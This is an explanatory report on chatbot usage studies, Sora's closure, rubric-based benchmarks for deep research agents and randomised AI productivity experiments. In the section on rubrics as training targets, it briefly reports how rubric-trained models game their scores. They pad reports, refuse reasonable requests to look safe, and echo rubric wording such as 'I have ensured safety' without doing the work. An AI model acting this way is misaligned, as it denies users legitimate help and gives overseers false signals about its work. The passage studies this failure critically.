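People use different chatbots for different things. *ShareChat* (2025) sorted public conversations from five products into the same seven topics. Seeking information was the largest of the named topics on ChatGPT (34.2%), Gemini (38.3%) and xAI's Grok (42.8%), and it reached 63.3% on Perplexity, which is built around search. Claude had the largest share of technical help, at 17.0%. Media made up 4.4% of conversations on Grok, the highest share of the five, and 0.7% on Perplexity. The study probably undercounts eye-catching generation,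 because it covers only conversations that users made public, and someone who wants to show off a picture will usually post the picture and not the chat.

Writing is the most common use in another public dataset. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examined Australian conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users of a third-party chatbot agreed to make public. Writing made up 33% and seeking information 20%. Practical guidance made up 15%, about half its share in OpenAI's global figures. WildChat users may differ from ordinary ChatGPT users in many ways besides nationality, so the gap is weak evidence about national habits and better evidence that the most common use depends on whose conversations a study collects.

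Google published its own study, ATLAS, in July 2026. PPC Land reports that it covers 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, across the Gemini app, Gemini's programming interface and AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google's search engine. Over 86% of conversations took place outside work, according to Fox Business' *Google launches global study of millions of AI chats*. Google found that among occupations that used AI at all, the median one used it for only 21% of tasks, mostly to assist people and rarely to automate tasks fully.

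ATLAS also compares what people ask with how Americans spend their days. Search Engine Journal reports that people ask about government paperwork, health, money, legal matters and what to buy far more often than they deal with these things. They ask much less about eating, dressing, cleaning and watching television, which take up far more time. This fits the case for everyday research help, since people seem to turn to AI when they have to find out something unfamiliar and a mistake could hurt them, like the tenant with the sixty-page lease.

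But AI Mode is a search product, so its users mostly come with questions, which tilts the sample towards information. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* lists many uses that ATLAS leaves out, including AI in Google's office programs, its translation service and agents that write code. Some of Google's categories also combine research and generation. "Non-routine cognitive tasks", for example, includes both hypothesis testing and creative design, so a high figure for that category wouldn't favour either.

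### The rise and closure of Sora

The clearest case of a product for eye-catching generation is OpenAI's Sora. On 30 September 2025, the company released its second video model, Sora 2, with an app for making and sharing clips. The model could generate video with matching speech and sound effects. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI promised more accurate physics and said that such systems would be critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world. The company thus presented Sora partly as a research project, although most people encountered it as a stream of short videos. In *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, The Information recalls it for the memes of Sam Altman that people made with it.

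OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after its launch. The Information describes the closure as part of wider cuts to "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity. *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on The Information's reporting, adds that Sora cost too much to build and run, and that OpenAI considered language models and ChatGPT a better investment. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI also ended a partnership with Disney worth about a billion dollars and moved resources to coding tools and AI for businesses.

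The closure of Sora is weak evidence that showpieces are worth little, because it was a decision about computing power. The formula for net benefit in the previous section counts only the user's hours, because the user doesn't pay for the servers directly. The company does pay for them, and a clip can give someone a lot of pleasure and still earn less than the same servers would earn by writing code for a bank. The money also went to coding and business tools, and much of that is neither research help nor showpiece generation, so OpenAI wasn't simply choosing research help over showpieces.

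The Information notes that xAI and Google continued with video while OpenAI cut it. OpenAI kept its image generator and directed people who visited Sora's old page to make pictures in ChatGPT, where image requests were rising. Still pictures are eye-catching too, so OpenAI had given up an expensive kind of eye-catching generation while a cheaper kind was doing well.

Sora may also come back as a tool for professionals. In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive, was starting a company to train video models for filmmakers, with partners including Bill Peebles, who had led Sora. By October, OpenAI was in talks to let the company adapt Sora and sell it to the film industry in return for a stake in the startup. They hadn't agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get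 the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

If they reach a deal, some of Sora's output will be made for practical use rather than for show. A director who plans a difficult shot with a generated clip is using it as a working tool, much as a shop uses a product photograph. Judging video models by the clips people post online would miss that use, just as judging chatbots by their poems would miss the nurse's ward audit. If research help is undervalued because the public sees only the flashy uses of AI, the same may be true of practical uses of video.

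### Frequency of use is not value

Counting requests gives each one equal weight. Suppose a man makes a hundred pictures of his dog as a Roman emperor and asks once whether two of his medicines are safe to take together. A usage study would count a hundred image requests and one health request, although the health answer could keep him out of hospital, or put him there if it is wrong. If the pictures kept his grandchildren laughing for a weekend, that has value too, and it would be odd to leave it out because nobody learned anything.

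Data analysis made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, and media reached about 7%. For the two to have the same total value, the average data analysis message would have to be worth about 17 times as much as the average media message. We can't tell from the message shares whether it is, but that is quite plausible if one in ten data analysis messages saves someone an afternoon, and implausible if most are requests to average a column of figures.

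The value of AI help also depends on what people would have done without it. Chatterji and colleagues consider seeking information in ChatGPT a very close substitute for a web search. If so, a typical answer adds only what ChatGPT offers over a search engine, perhaps a saving of half a minute. Most people who ask for a picture of a dragon over London couldn't have painted it themselves. On this measure, many pictures add more than many answers do, which goes against the claim that research help is worth more.

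AI has a clearer advantage over web search when the search is harder. Sethi's long searches turned up pages that an ordinary search engine would have missed. The most common information seeking therefore probably gains least from AI, and the strongest examples of research help are likely to be a small part of that 20%.

Satisfaction is no better as a guide to value. Chatterji and colleagues had a model rate how well exchanges went, partly from what the user wrote next. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises the ratings by topic. Conversations in which people chatted or expressed themselves did best, with seven good exchanges for each bad one. Multimedia and technical help did worst, at about two to one. Requests for advice also scored higher than requests to produce something. But these ratings measure whether the user seemed content at the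 time, so the high score for small talk doesn't show that it is the most valuable use of AI.

People also seldom test the answers they get. In the Rutgers panel's conversations about politics, users asked for evidence in only 0.22% and cited an outside source in 0.36%. In four out of five disputes over an answer, the user mainly restated an existing opinion. Some users surely checked elsewhere without telling ChatGPT, so these figures understate how often people check. Still, a user's satisfaction with an unchecked answer is weak evidence that the answer was right.

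Economists measure value more directly, by what people would pay. In a choice experiment, researchers offer people options at different prices, such as keeping a service or giving it up for a sum of money, and use their choices to work out what it is worth to them. Chatterji and colleagues cite Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), who used such experiments to estimate that generative AI's consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, was at least $97 billion in the United States in 2024. The estimate covers generative AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of that value comes from searches, emails or pictures.

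Researchers could ask people how much money they would want in return for giving up making AI pictures for a month, and how much for giving up using AI to look things up. The answers about pictures would be fairly reliable, because people can see what they are getting. The answers about research help would depend on how useful people believe it is. The researcher with the swapped country codes would ask for a lot to give up an agent that was wasting her time, while Reiter's student, who didn't know that GPT could help, would have asked for little.

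## Benchmarks of research help and how they are scored

Researchers benchmark AI systems by giving them the same tasks and scoring the results by a fixed rule, rather than relying on users' opinions. The rule is easy to write when each task has one right answer. For example, *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that asks for the material with a particular band gap and a particular density of crystal defects. An agent may need a long search to find the answer, but a program can mark it instantly because it is the name of one compound.

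Reproductions of published results are also easy to check. An agent reruns the analysis with the paper's data and code, and its result either matches the published number or doesn't.

Tasks like these leave out much of research. Someone else has already chosen the question, the answer is short, and the agent doesn't have to weigh conflicting sources. An agent that reproduces a flawed analysis gets full marks. *AAAR-1.0* comes closer to daily scientific work by having models check equations in papers, design experiments and find weaknesses in a submission. Only the equation task has clear right answers.

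Most research help produces a longer answer, such as a report, and two good reports on the same question may share almost no sentences. So researchers score long answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.

### How rubric scoring works

Suppose the committee of a village hall wants to know whether to replace its oil boiler with a heat pump. Scoring an AI system's answer takes five steps (the criteria and weights are made up):

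1. Someone writes the prompt, which here is the committee's question.
2. The system searches the web and returns a report.
3. Someone writes the criteria and gives each a weight. The report should compare running costs (5), consider the hall's insulation (3) and mention grants (2). It loses 4 if it recommends a pump too weak to heat the hall.
4. A model judge reads the report and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the report meets it.
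5. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that apply and divides by the sum of the positive weights.

A report that compares the costs and considers the insulation but recommends the weak pump scores (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

Sharma and colleagues use this formula, and their judges can also give half marks. A second report that is vague about both costs and insulation, but recommends nothing unsuitable, would score (2.5 + 1.5) ÷ 10, which is also 0.4. A committee that followed the first report would end up with a cold hall, while one that read the second would only lose time.

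ResearchRubrics gives each criterion a weight from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are essential to a report, and those weighted −4 or −5 describe errors serious enough to make it harmful or ruin its reasoning. Sharma and colleagues call these criteria mandatory and analyse them separately, because a report that scores 60% overall could have a dangerous gap or just lack polish.

Some criteria cover things the user didn't ask for but would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Others test whether the report draws conclusions from several sources or only lists the sources. In the 2025 tests, these two groups accounted for 45–50% of all failures.

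### Who writes the criteria

The main benchmarks differ most in who decides what a good report contains. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, leave much of that decision to a model. They started with 96,147 questions from users of a chatbot with web search, found 44,019 that called for deep research, and used the mix of topics to plan 100 tasks in 22 fields. People with doctorates or long experience in each field proposed the tasks. For each task, a model judge writes criteria for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and sets the weight of each.

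The judge marks every report alongside a reference report, because judges that saw only one report gave almost everything high marks. The score is the report's marks divided by the sum of its own marks and the reference's:

score = 100 × report ÷ (report + reference)

A report as good as the reference therefore scores 50. Google's Gemini produced the reference reports in April 2025. The formula also squeezes the best scores together. If the judge gives the reference 80% of full marks, a perfect report scores only 100 ÷ 1.8, or 55.6.

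A separate measure covers citations. A model splits the report into statements, opens the page cited for each one and decides whether the page supports it. A statement can pass this check and still be false if the page is wrong. In the original tests, Gemini's reports averaged 111 supported citations, with 81% accuracy, and Perplexity's averaged 31, with 90% accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues object that this method is circular, because a model marks reports using criteria that a model wrote, against a reference that a model also wrote. Most of the DeepResearch Bench team changed the method for its successor, *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), which takes its criteria from investigative articles by human experts. Meituan's LongCat team (2026) says in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* that software extracted the criteria and people revised them, with more than 400 hours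 of expert review. The 132 tasks have 9,430 criteria, about 71 each, and a report's score is the share of criteria it meets.

Sharma and colleagues had people write all 2,593 criteria for their 101 prompts without using models. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of work. One person drafted each prompt with its criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third reviewed the result. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning they had a strong scientific or technical background and skill in designing tests. They worked on subjects they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists. Some of the prompts came from user forums, and the topics include ordinary consumer questions, history and machine learning.

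*ResearchQA* (2025) is larger but somewhat less carefully built. Its 21,400 questions in 75 fields come from published survey articles, in which specialists summarise the research on a topic. A model, GPT-4.1 mini, extracted the questions and the scoring criteria. The questions are unevenly distributed, with 7,500 on health and medicine, 362 on the humanities and 55 on economics, so an overall score is a poor measure of how well a system would help an economist.

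Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed *DRBench Pro* to measure how much of a subject a report covers. They start with a Wikipedia article, such as the one on the television executive Lew Grade, and follow its links for up to three steps to build a tree of connected topics. Each task uses ten branches of a tree. Every link in those branches becomes a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two linked topics. The 144 tasks have 44,102 criteria, about 306 per task.

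The overall coverage score is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, √(breadth × depth). Breadth is how many of the branches a report covers, and depth is how far it follows chains of related topics. A report gets less credit for a distant topic if it skipped the link that leads there. The geometric mean penalises imbalance, so a report with a breadth of 80 and a depth of 20 scores 40, while one with 50 for both scores 50.

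Claude Opus 5 did best of 16 agents, with a breadth of 53.09%, a depth of 61.91% and an overall coverage of 57.04%. (The overall figure is an average of the results for each task, so it isn't exactly the geometric mean of the other two.)

Claude Opus 4.8 chose the topics and wrote the criteria, which may have helped Opus 5, a newer Claude model. To test this, Huang and colleagues had a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild the benchmark, and compared four agents on ten cases. Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, and all four agents' scores dropped by 12 to 18 points. A score of 57% on the original benchmark therefore means 57% of what Opus 4.8 chose from Wikipedia, and another model would have chosen differently.

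### Fixed checks, expert marks and planted traps

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, May 2026) uses 70 tasks from management consulting, each with two to four files, such as spreadsheets and reports. The files contain deliberate traps, such as units that differ between tables or a footnote that contradicts the text. At least one calculation in each task has a tempting shortcut that gives the wrong answer, such as taking a simple average when the figures need weighting.

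The marking has two parts. The first is about 15 yes-or-no checks per task, such as whether a particular figure is right. For the second, a former consultant from a leading firm gives 0 to 3 marks each for accuracy, reasoning, relevance, execution and format, and a second expert reviews the marking. A report is acceptable if it passes at least 80% of the checks, averages at least 2.5 marks and has no zeros.

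OpenAI's o3 deep research produced an acceptable report on 11 of the 70 tasks (15.7%). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research each did so on nine (12.9%).

Asthana and colleagues also calculate a combined score out of 100. The checks and the experts' marks count equally, but any zero from the expert reduces the whole score to zero. A report that passes 90% of the checks and gets marks of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 therefore scores zero instead of 85. This rule suits work in which one mistake can ruin the whole result. In one task, a single wrong revenue figure would commit a company to spending about €4.5 billion. The village hall report that recommended the weak pump would probably get a zero for accuracy or reasoning, and so score zero overall.

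On the combined score, o3 got 61.4, Gemini 52.6 and Claude 38.5, although Claude and Gemini had the same number of acceptable reports. Claude's reports failed outright on 41.4% of tasks, compared with 10.0% for o3. Companies have since released much stronger models, so these figures are out of date as a guide to what agents can do. They still show how much the ranking depends on whether the score counts acceptable reports, averages report quality or penalizes outright failures.

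### Scores in late 2026

The highest published scores on the six benchmarks come from different systems and mean different things. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the one for ResearchQA.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the score means | Highest score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 | 50 = level with Gemini's report of April 2025 | 55.99, ATH-Voicepica (September 2026) | LongCat team |
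| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | Share of criteria met | 51.35, LongCat (September 2026) | LongCat team |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | Weighted share of criteria met, minus penalties | 79.83, LongCat (September 2026) | LongCat team |
| ResearchQA | 21,400 | Share of criteria covered | 79.8, Dr.Credit (2026) | Zhu and colleagues |
| DRBench Pro | 144 | Breadth and depth of coverage | 57.04, Claude Opus 5 (October 2026) | Huang and colleagues |
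| Consulting benchmark | 70 | Share of reports good enough to accept | 15.7, o3 deep research (May 2026) | Asthana and colleagues |

The LongCat team also tested the deep research products that most people would use. ChatGPT scored 54.95 on DeepResearch Bench, 47.16 on its successor and 74.21 on ResearchRubrics. Claude scored 53.43, 48.18 and 72.91, and Gemini scored 50.21, 46.72 and 64.92. The team used Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's lighter line of models, so the Gemini scores don't measure Google's best model.

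ResearchRubrics shows how quickly these systems are improving. With no partial credit, the best score rose from 61.5% of the weighted criteria in November 2025 to almost 80% ten months later.

Which system scores best depends on the benchmark. In the LongCat team's comparison, Claude was ahead of ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench II but behind it on the other two benchmarks. On DRBench Pro, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by more than nine points. Gaps of a point or less don't show which system is better. LongCat's lead over ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench was 0.30 points, and the LongCat team says its results don't establish statistical significance.

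### How well model judges agree with experts

A model judge costs much less than having an expert read a long report. Du and colleagues paid about 13 cents a task for theirs. But that money is wasted if the judge's scores correlate poorly with an expert's.

To test the judge, Du and colleagues had three experts score each of the reports that four systems wrote for the 50 Chinese tasks. When two reports on the same task were compared, the judge preferred the same one as the experts in 71.33% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A judge given only a simple instruction to score the reports agreed with the experts in 58.89% of pairs.

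The experts agreed with one another on only 68.44% of pairs, less often than the judge agreed with them. Each expert has personal preferences, so a judge that follows what most experts value will agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with one another. The judge's higher agreement therefore doesn't mean that its judgments are better than theirs.

Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 99.54% between the judge's average marks for each system and the experts'. But this covers only four systems, and the simple judge reached 98.89%. Model judges seem good at identifying which system is better on average, but much worse at identifying the better of two particular reports, which is what a user choosing between reports needs.

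Other studies compare verdicts on single criteria. Sharma and colleagues had nine people mark 303 reports and measured their agreement with model judges by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each verdict, such as "met", macro-F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the people agreed with and the share of the people's "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. It then averages the results across verdicts. Agreement was 0.72–0.76 when the judge chose between "met" and "not met", but only 0.53–0.57 when it could also choose "partly met".

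Huang and colleagues found higher agreement, 0.893, on 3,695 verdicts from 12 reports. Their criteria are probably easier to mark. A judge can more easily tell whether a report covers the link between two named topics than whether it draws sound conclusions from several studies.

Agreement also depends on how the criteria are worded. It rose by a few points when Sharma and colleagues added short examples, and fell by 15 to 20 points when they had a model rewrite the criteria in more detail. The longer criteria presumably gave the judge more ways to misread the intended meaning.

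A model judge can agree with people and still score a report wrongly, because both can miss the same errors. *DEER*, which presents another benchmark of expert reports, warns that model judges may miss errors that take specialist knowledge to spot. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tests whether rubrics catch factual errors. Researchers copied 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each copy, such as names and dates, to plausible false ones. A good rubric should score the original higher. The corrupted copy scored as well or better in 99 of the 750 pairs (13.2%) when a model wrote the criteria from the question alone, and in 46 pairs (6.1%) when the criteria came from specific evidence.

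Even with the same judge, the LongCat team warns, "unchanged content can receive different rubric judgments". Changing the judge also shifts scores. When GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge for DeepResearch Bench, the four deep research systems from the original study each gained about a point and kept their order. Gemini's system stayed ahead of OpenAI's under a judge from OpenAI, which is some evidence against the suspicion that Gemini had won because a Gemini model was the judge. But some of the leading systems in 2026 are less than a point apart, so scores from different judges aren't comparable.

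### Whether the scores measure good research

Even a perfectly consistent judge can be checked against experts only where the experts agree. In their study of human marks, Du and colleagues found that on 13 of the 50 tasks, marks varied more between experts than between reports. They reasonably left those tasks out when they calculated how closely the judge's marks followed the experts' within each task. The correlation on the other 37 tasks was about 0.60. If the other tasks in the benchmark are similar, about a quarter of them have no agreed standard of a good report.

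Public answers cause a different problem, because the agents under test can find them on the web. Sharma and colleagues released all their prompts and criteria, and the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard shows the reports and scores of earlier systems. DeepResearch Bench II is especially exposed because an agent that finds the expert's original article has found most of the answer. Li and colleagues therefore block those articles, and a report scores −1 on any criterion it meets by citing one. The rule can't catch an agent that reads the article and cites something else, or one that finds the article's findings on another page.

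Another defence is to keep changing the tasks. The tasks in *DRACO* (2026) come from real requests to Perplexity's deep research system. The researchers rewrote these requests to make them harder and to protect users' privacy, and designed the process so that software can keep producing new tasks, with people checking the results. New tasks can't have leaked yet, but they make it harder to compare scores from year to year.

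Huang and colleagues checked whether their questions gave away the answers by comparing 24 questions with 7,385 topic titles that the agents weren't supposed to see. The questions revealed only eight of the titles. But all the criteria come from Wikipedia, which may favour agents that search it. Qwen3.8 Max covered 36.53% with its own web search and 47.94% when it could search only a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The two setups also differed in how the agent organised its work, so Wikipedia may explain only part of the gain.

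The most serious criticism is that rubrics reward coverage over insight. A judge can easily check whether a report mentions a fact, but a good researcher also knows which facts to leave out. The published scores for DeepResearch Bench II imply that roughly three quarters of its criteria are about recalling information and about 15% are about analysis. LongCat, for example, met 46.42% of the recall criteria, 60.69% of the analysis criteria and 83.13% of the presentation criteria, for a total of 51.35%.

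Longer reports also tend to score higher. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of 0.24–0.28 between length and score for Gemini and ChatGPT. They note that long reports may contain more of what the criteria ask for, and that only an experiment that varied length without changing the information could show whether length itself raises scores.

The LongCat team acknowledges that its system prioritizes evidence and coverage, and that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive. On DeepResearch Bench, LongCat scored 56.21 for comprehensiveness but 49.96 for readability, slightly worse than the April 2025 Gemini reports used as the reference. Sethi also found reports bloated and kept only the links.

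Huang and colleagues defend their focus on coverage by arguing that checking facts catches false statements but can't penalise a report for what it leaves out. They also had three experts rate 72 reports for breadth, depth and overall quality. The coverage score ranked the reports on each task much as the experts' overall ratings did, with an average correlation of 0.833, compared with 0.597 for a simple count of the criteria met. So experts value well-structured coverage. However, they rated breadth and depth alongside overall quality, which may have led them to give coverage more weight than they otherwise would have.

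*RubricAtlas* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It scores whether a report includes the analyses that expert reports on similar subjects usually contain. It leaves the validity of the arguments out of the total because the researchers' general rules for judging arguments need more testing. A score clearly labelled as measuring only completeness is more useful than a total that counts a bad argument the same way as a missing paragraph.

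All these scores also depend only on the final report. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) criticises DeepResearch Bench for this, because a report can't show how well the agent searched and reasoned. This matters to users because an agent that reaches the right conclusion by reading thirty studies is more likely to be right next time than one that reaches it from a press release.

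### Rubrics as training targets

Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. The model writes several reports on the same question, a judge scores each one against a rubric, and training makes the model more likely to write reports like the ones that scored well. This method, reinforcement learning, used to work best for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but rubrics let developers use it for reports too.

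Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, and raised its average score with search tools across four benchmarks from 37.6 to 61.7. That is close to the 63.6 that Kimi K3, a far stronger model, averaged with the same tools. The training method also gives the model credit during the search for each page it opens, based on how much new support the page adds for each criterion, so a second page with the same facts gets no credit.

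Mei, Gu and colleagues argue in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that writing a good rubric is itself a research task. They have a model search for the relevant facts and common mistakes before it writes the criteria. With 1,000 training examples, their small model reached 73.7 on ResearchQA, ahead of similar models trained on many times more. They also let the model write the criteria for its own training. The first round made it better at exam questions but worse at research tasks, and later rounds reversed much of that decline.

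A score becomes less informative once developers train models to raise it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes three ways a model can satisfy a rubric's wording without doing what the rubric was meant to reward. The model can pad a report to seem complete, meet one criterion at the expense of another (for example, by refusing reasonable requests to score well on safety), or repeat the rubric's own words, such as "I have ensured safety", without doing the work. Judges that miss planted errors make this worse, because training doesn't reward a model for removing a false date that the judge fails to detect.

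Zhu and colleagues' main defence is that they trained on one set of questions and tested on three other benchmarks. The gains carried over, so the model hadn't just memorised one rubric. But all the benchmarks use model judges, and the model may have learned what such judges score highly. The scores are consistent with this. The small model beat Kimi K3 by 79.8 to 76.7 on ResearchQA, where a model wrote the criteria, but lost by 50.3 to 58.0 on ResearchRubrics, where people wrote them. That is only weak evidence because the benchmarks differ in other ways, including how much they require beyond what the prompt asks.

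*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) offers a partial remedy by training a model to write criteria that reflect which reports people prefer, then using those criteria to train a research agent. The agent scored higher on DeepResearch Bench than agents trained on general criteria written by people or on criteria from GPT-5, although the final scores still came from a model judge. Shan and Shao suggest looking for cases where rubric scores rise and human preferences don't, which requires developers to keep paying people to read reports.

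### Being right once and being right every time

A benchmark score usually comes from one attempt at each task, but users need to know how often a system gets things wrong. The LongCat team says its margins of error reflect differences between questions but not how much a system's reports vary between attempts.

Suppose two systems each answer 95% of a test's questions correctly on one try. The first always fails on the same questions, so if it took the test five times, it would get 95% of the questions right all five times. The second makes its mistakes at random, so it would get only about 77% right all five times (0.95⁵). A single try gives both systems the same score, but the first is easier to work with because its users can learn which questions not to give it.

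The same arithmetic applies within a single report. If each statement has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a report with 50 statements is completely right only about one time in five. One good report gives a user some reason to trust the system's next report, but less than the first one suggests.

Rubric benchmarks could measure consistency by running each prompt several times with slight rewording and reporting the worst result alongside the average. This would multiply the work, since every attempt needs a long search and marking.

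### What benchmarks leave out

Ehud Reiter made a broader criticism in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, written after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Reiter works on AI that supports patients, and he had found that language models often write things that upset them. GPT-4.5 seemed better at avoiding this, but a journalist told him that abilities outside the standard benchmarks attract less interest. Reiter called this circular, since few people care about an ability that has no benchmark and so few will pay to create one.

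Reiter also complained that popular benchmarks tested things few users do, such as solving mathematics problems and answering difficult science questions, so developers who aimed for high scores were improving models at the wrong things. AI has since proved important theorems, so its mathematical ability matters a great deal to mathematicians. But that doesn't help the patient, and his point about ordinary users stands.

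The rubric benchmarks address part of Reiter's complaint. He had asked for tests of a wide range of abilities that users care about, and these benchmarks are closer to that than another set of mathematics problems would be. Du and colleagues chose their topics from real users' questions, the DRACO tasks began as real requests, and Sharma and colleagues included everyday consumer topics. The benchmarks also score the kind of long answer that people want from a research assistant.

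These benchmarks test only one kind of help, in which an agent gets a single prompt, works alone and hands in a report. Nobody gives it new information partway through, asks it to explain a figure or decides which parts to check. Reiter would prefer more human evaluation and measurements of AI's effects in real use, though he suspected that neither would happen soon. Randomised experiments come closer to what he wanted, because they compare what people achieve with and without AI.

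## Randomised experiments on doing research work with AI

People who use AI for a job differ from people who don't, and they tend to use it for jobs that suit it, so a simple comparison mixes the effect of the AI with other differences between the people and the jobs. Randomly assigning who may use AI, or on which tasks, makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the AI.

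### Experienced programmers with the tools of early 2025

The best-known of these experiments used AI models that are now long out of date. Its finding about how badly people judge the help they get may have held up better than its finding about AI. For METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

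Each programmer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that job. They finished 246 jobs, averaging two hours each, and could use AI on 136 of them. On those, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Another programmer usually reviewed the work, and the recorded time included corrections, so careless work would not appear faster.

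Listing the tasks before randomisation made the comparison fairer. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or finished code changes. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code or encourage people to split a task into smaller pieces.

Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI as a change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

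In the raw data, jobs took 34% longer when the programmers could use AI. But judging by the programmers' own forecasts, the jobs randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder. After adjusting for that, Becker and colleagues estimated that jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
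| 34 economists' forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut the time for a job that would take two hours without it to about 1 hour 36 minutes, but measurements showed that AI had increased the time to about 2 hours 23 minutes on average.

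The programmers' forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long jobs from short ones. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. This is an easy mistake to make, because a person does each job only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some of the programmers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

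Becker and colleagues looked for the lost time in 84 hours of usable screen recordings. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the model's output, and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and checking and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time. These are the terms P, C and f × R in the formula for net benefit, and together they exceeded the time the AI saved.

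The programmers could choose not to use AI, and they did so in about one in six of the recorded jobs where it was allowed. If they had known when AI would help, being allowed to use it could hardly have slowed them down, so they must often have used it when it made the work take longer. Some said they used it more than usual because they were in an experiment, but the slowdown was about the same for those who said they had used it normally.

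Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of AI. They knew their projects extremely well, and the slowdown was worse on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that people gain over years on a project.

Many people who use AI for research are in a different position. A student who cannot program doesn't have five years of experience for the AI to match, and a script that merges survey files doesn't have to fit into a million lines of old code. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, a category that includes Raffel's fifteen-minute experiments. They also cite earlier experiments in which AI sped programmers up by 21% and 56%. The 56% figure came from writing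 a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the AI's training data.

One participant described another limit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, in case they were randomly assigned to work without it. They also left out large, open-ended tasks, which were hard to describe neatly, although AI might have helped more with them. They thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

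The slowdown went out of date quickly, but nobody has properly retested the gap between felt and measured speed. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times faster with AI. METR knew of only one study, by Becker and colleagues, that had both asked people about their gains and measured the same people's gains in the field. So there is strong evidence that 16 people were wrong by about 40 percentage points, but much weaker evidence about how wrong people are now. Someone who thinks AI cuts their working time by 20% when it adds 19% is wrong about whether to use it at all, while someone who thinks it makes them three times faster when it makes them twice as fast is just as wrong about the size of the effect but right to use it.

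### People who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with the latest tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects worked on more than 800 tasks. The rules were the same, but the pay was $50 an hour. AI now cut the returning programmers' time by an estimated 18%, with a margin of error from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, the estimated cut was 4%, with a margin of error from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

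Taken at face value, these figures suggest that AI had gone from slowing people down to speeding them up a little, though neither group's result rules out no effect. METR calls the figures an unreliable signal, mainly because more programmers than before refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left some jobs out of the study for the same reason. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to jobs that would take them 20 hours by hand.

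A calculation with made-up shares shows how much this could matter. Suppose programmers hold back one job in five. If AI saves 6% on the jobs they submit and would save 90% on the jobs they hold back, as in that programmer's example, the average saving over all jobs would be 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 90% = 22.8%, almost four times the measured figure.

Some participants also abandoned tasks after they were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and could no longer say how long a task had taken. The lower pay probably made refusals more common, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

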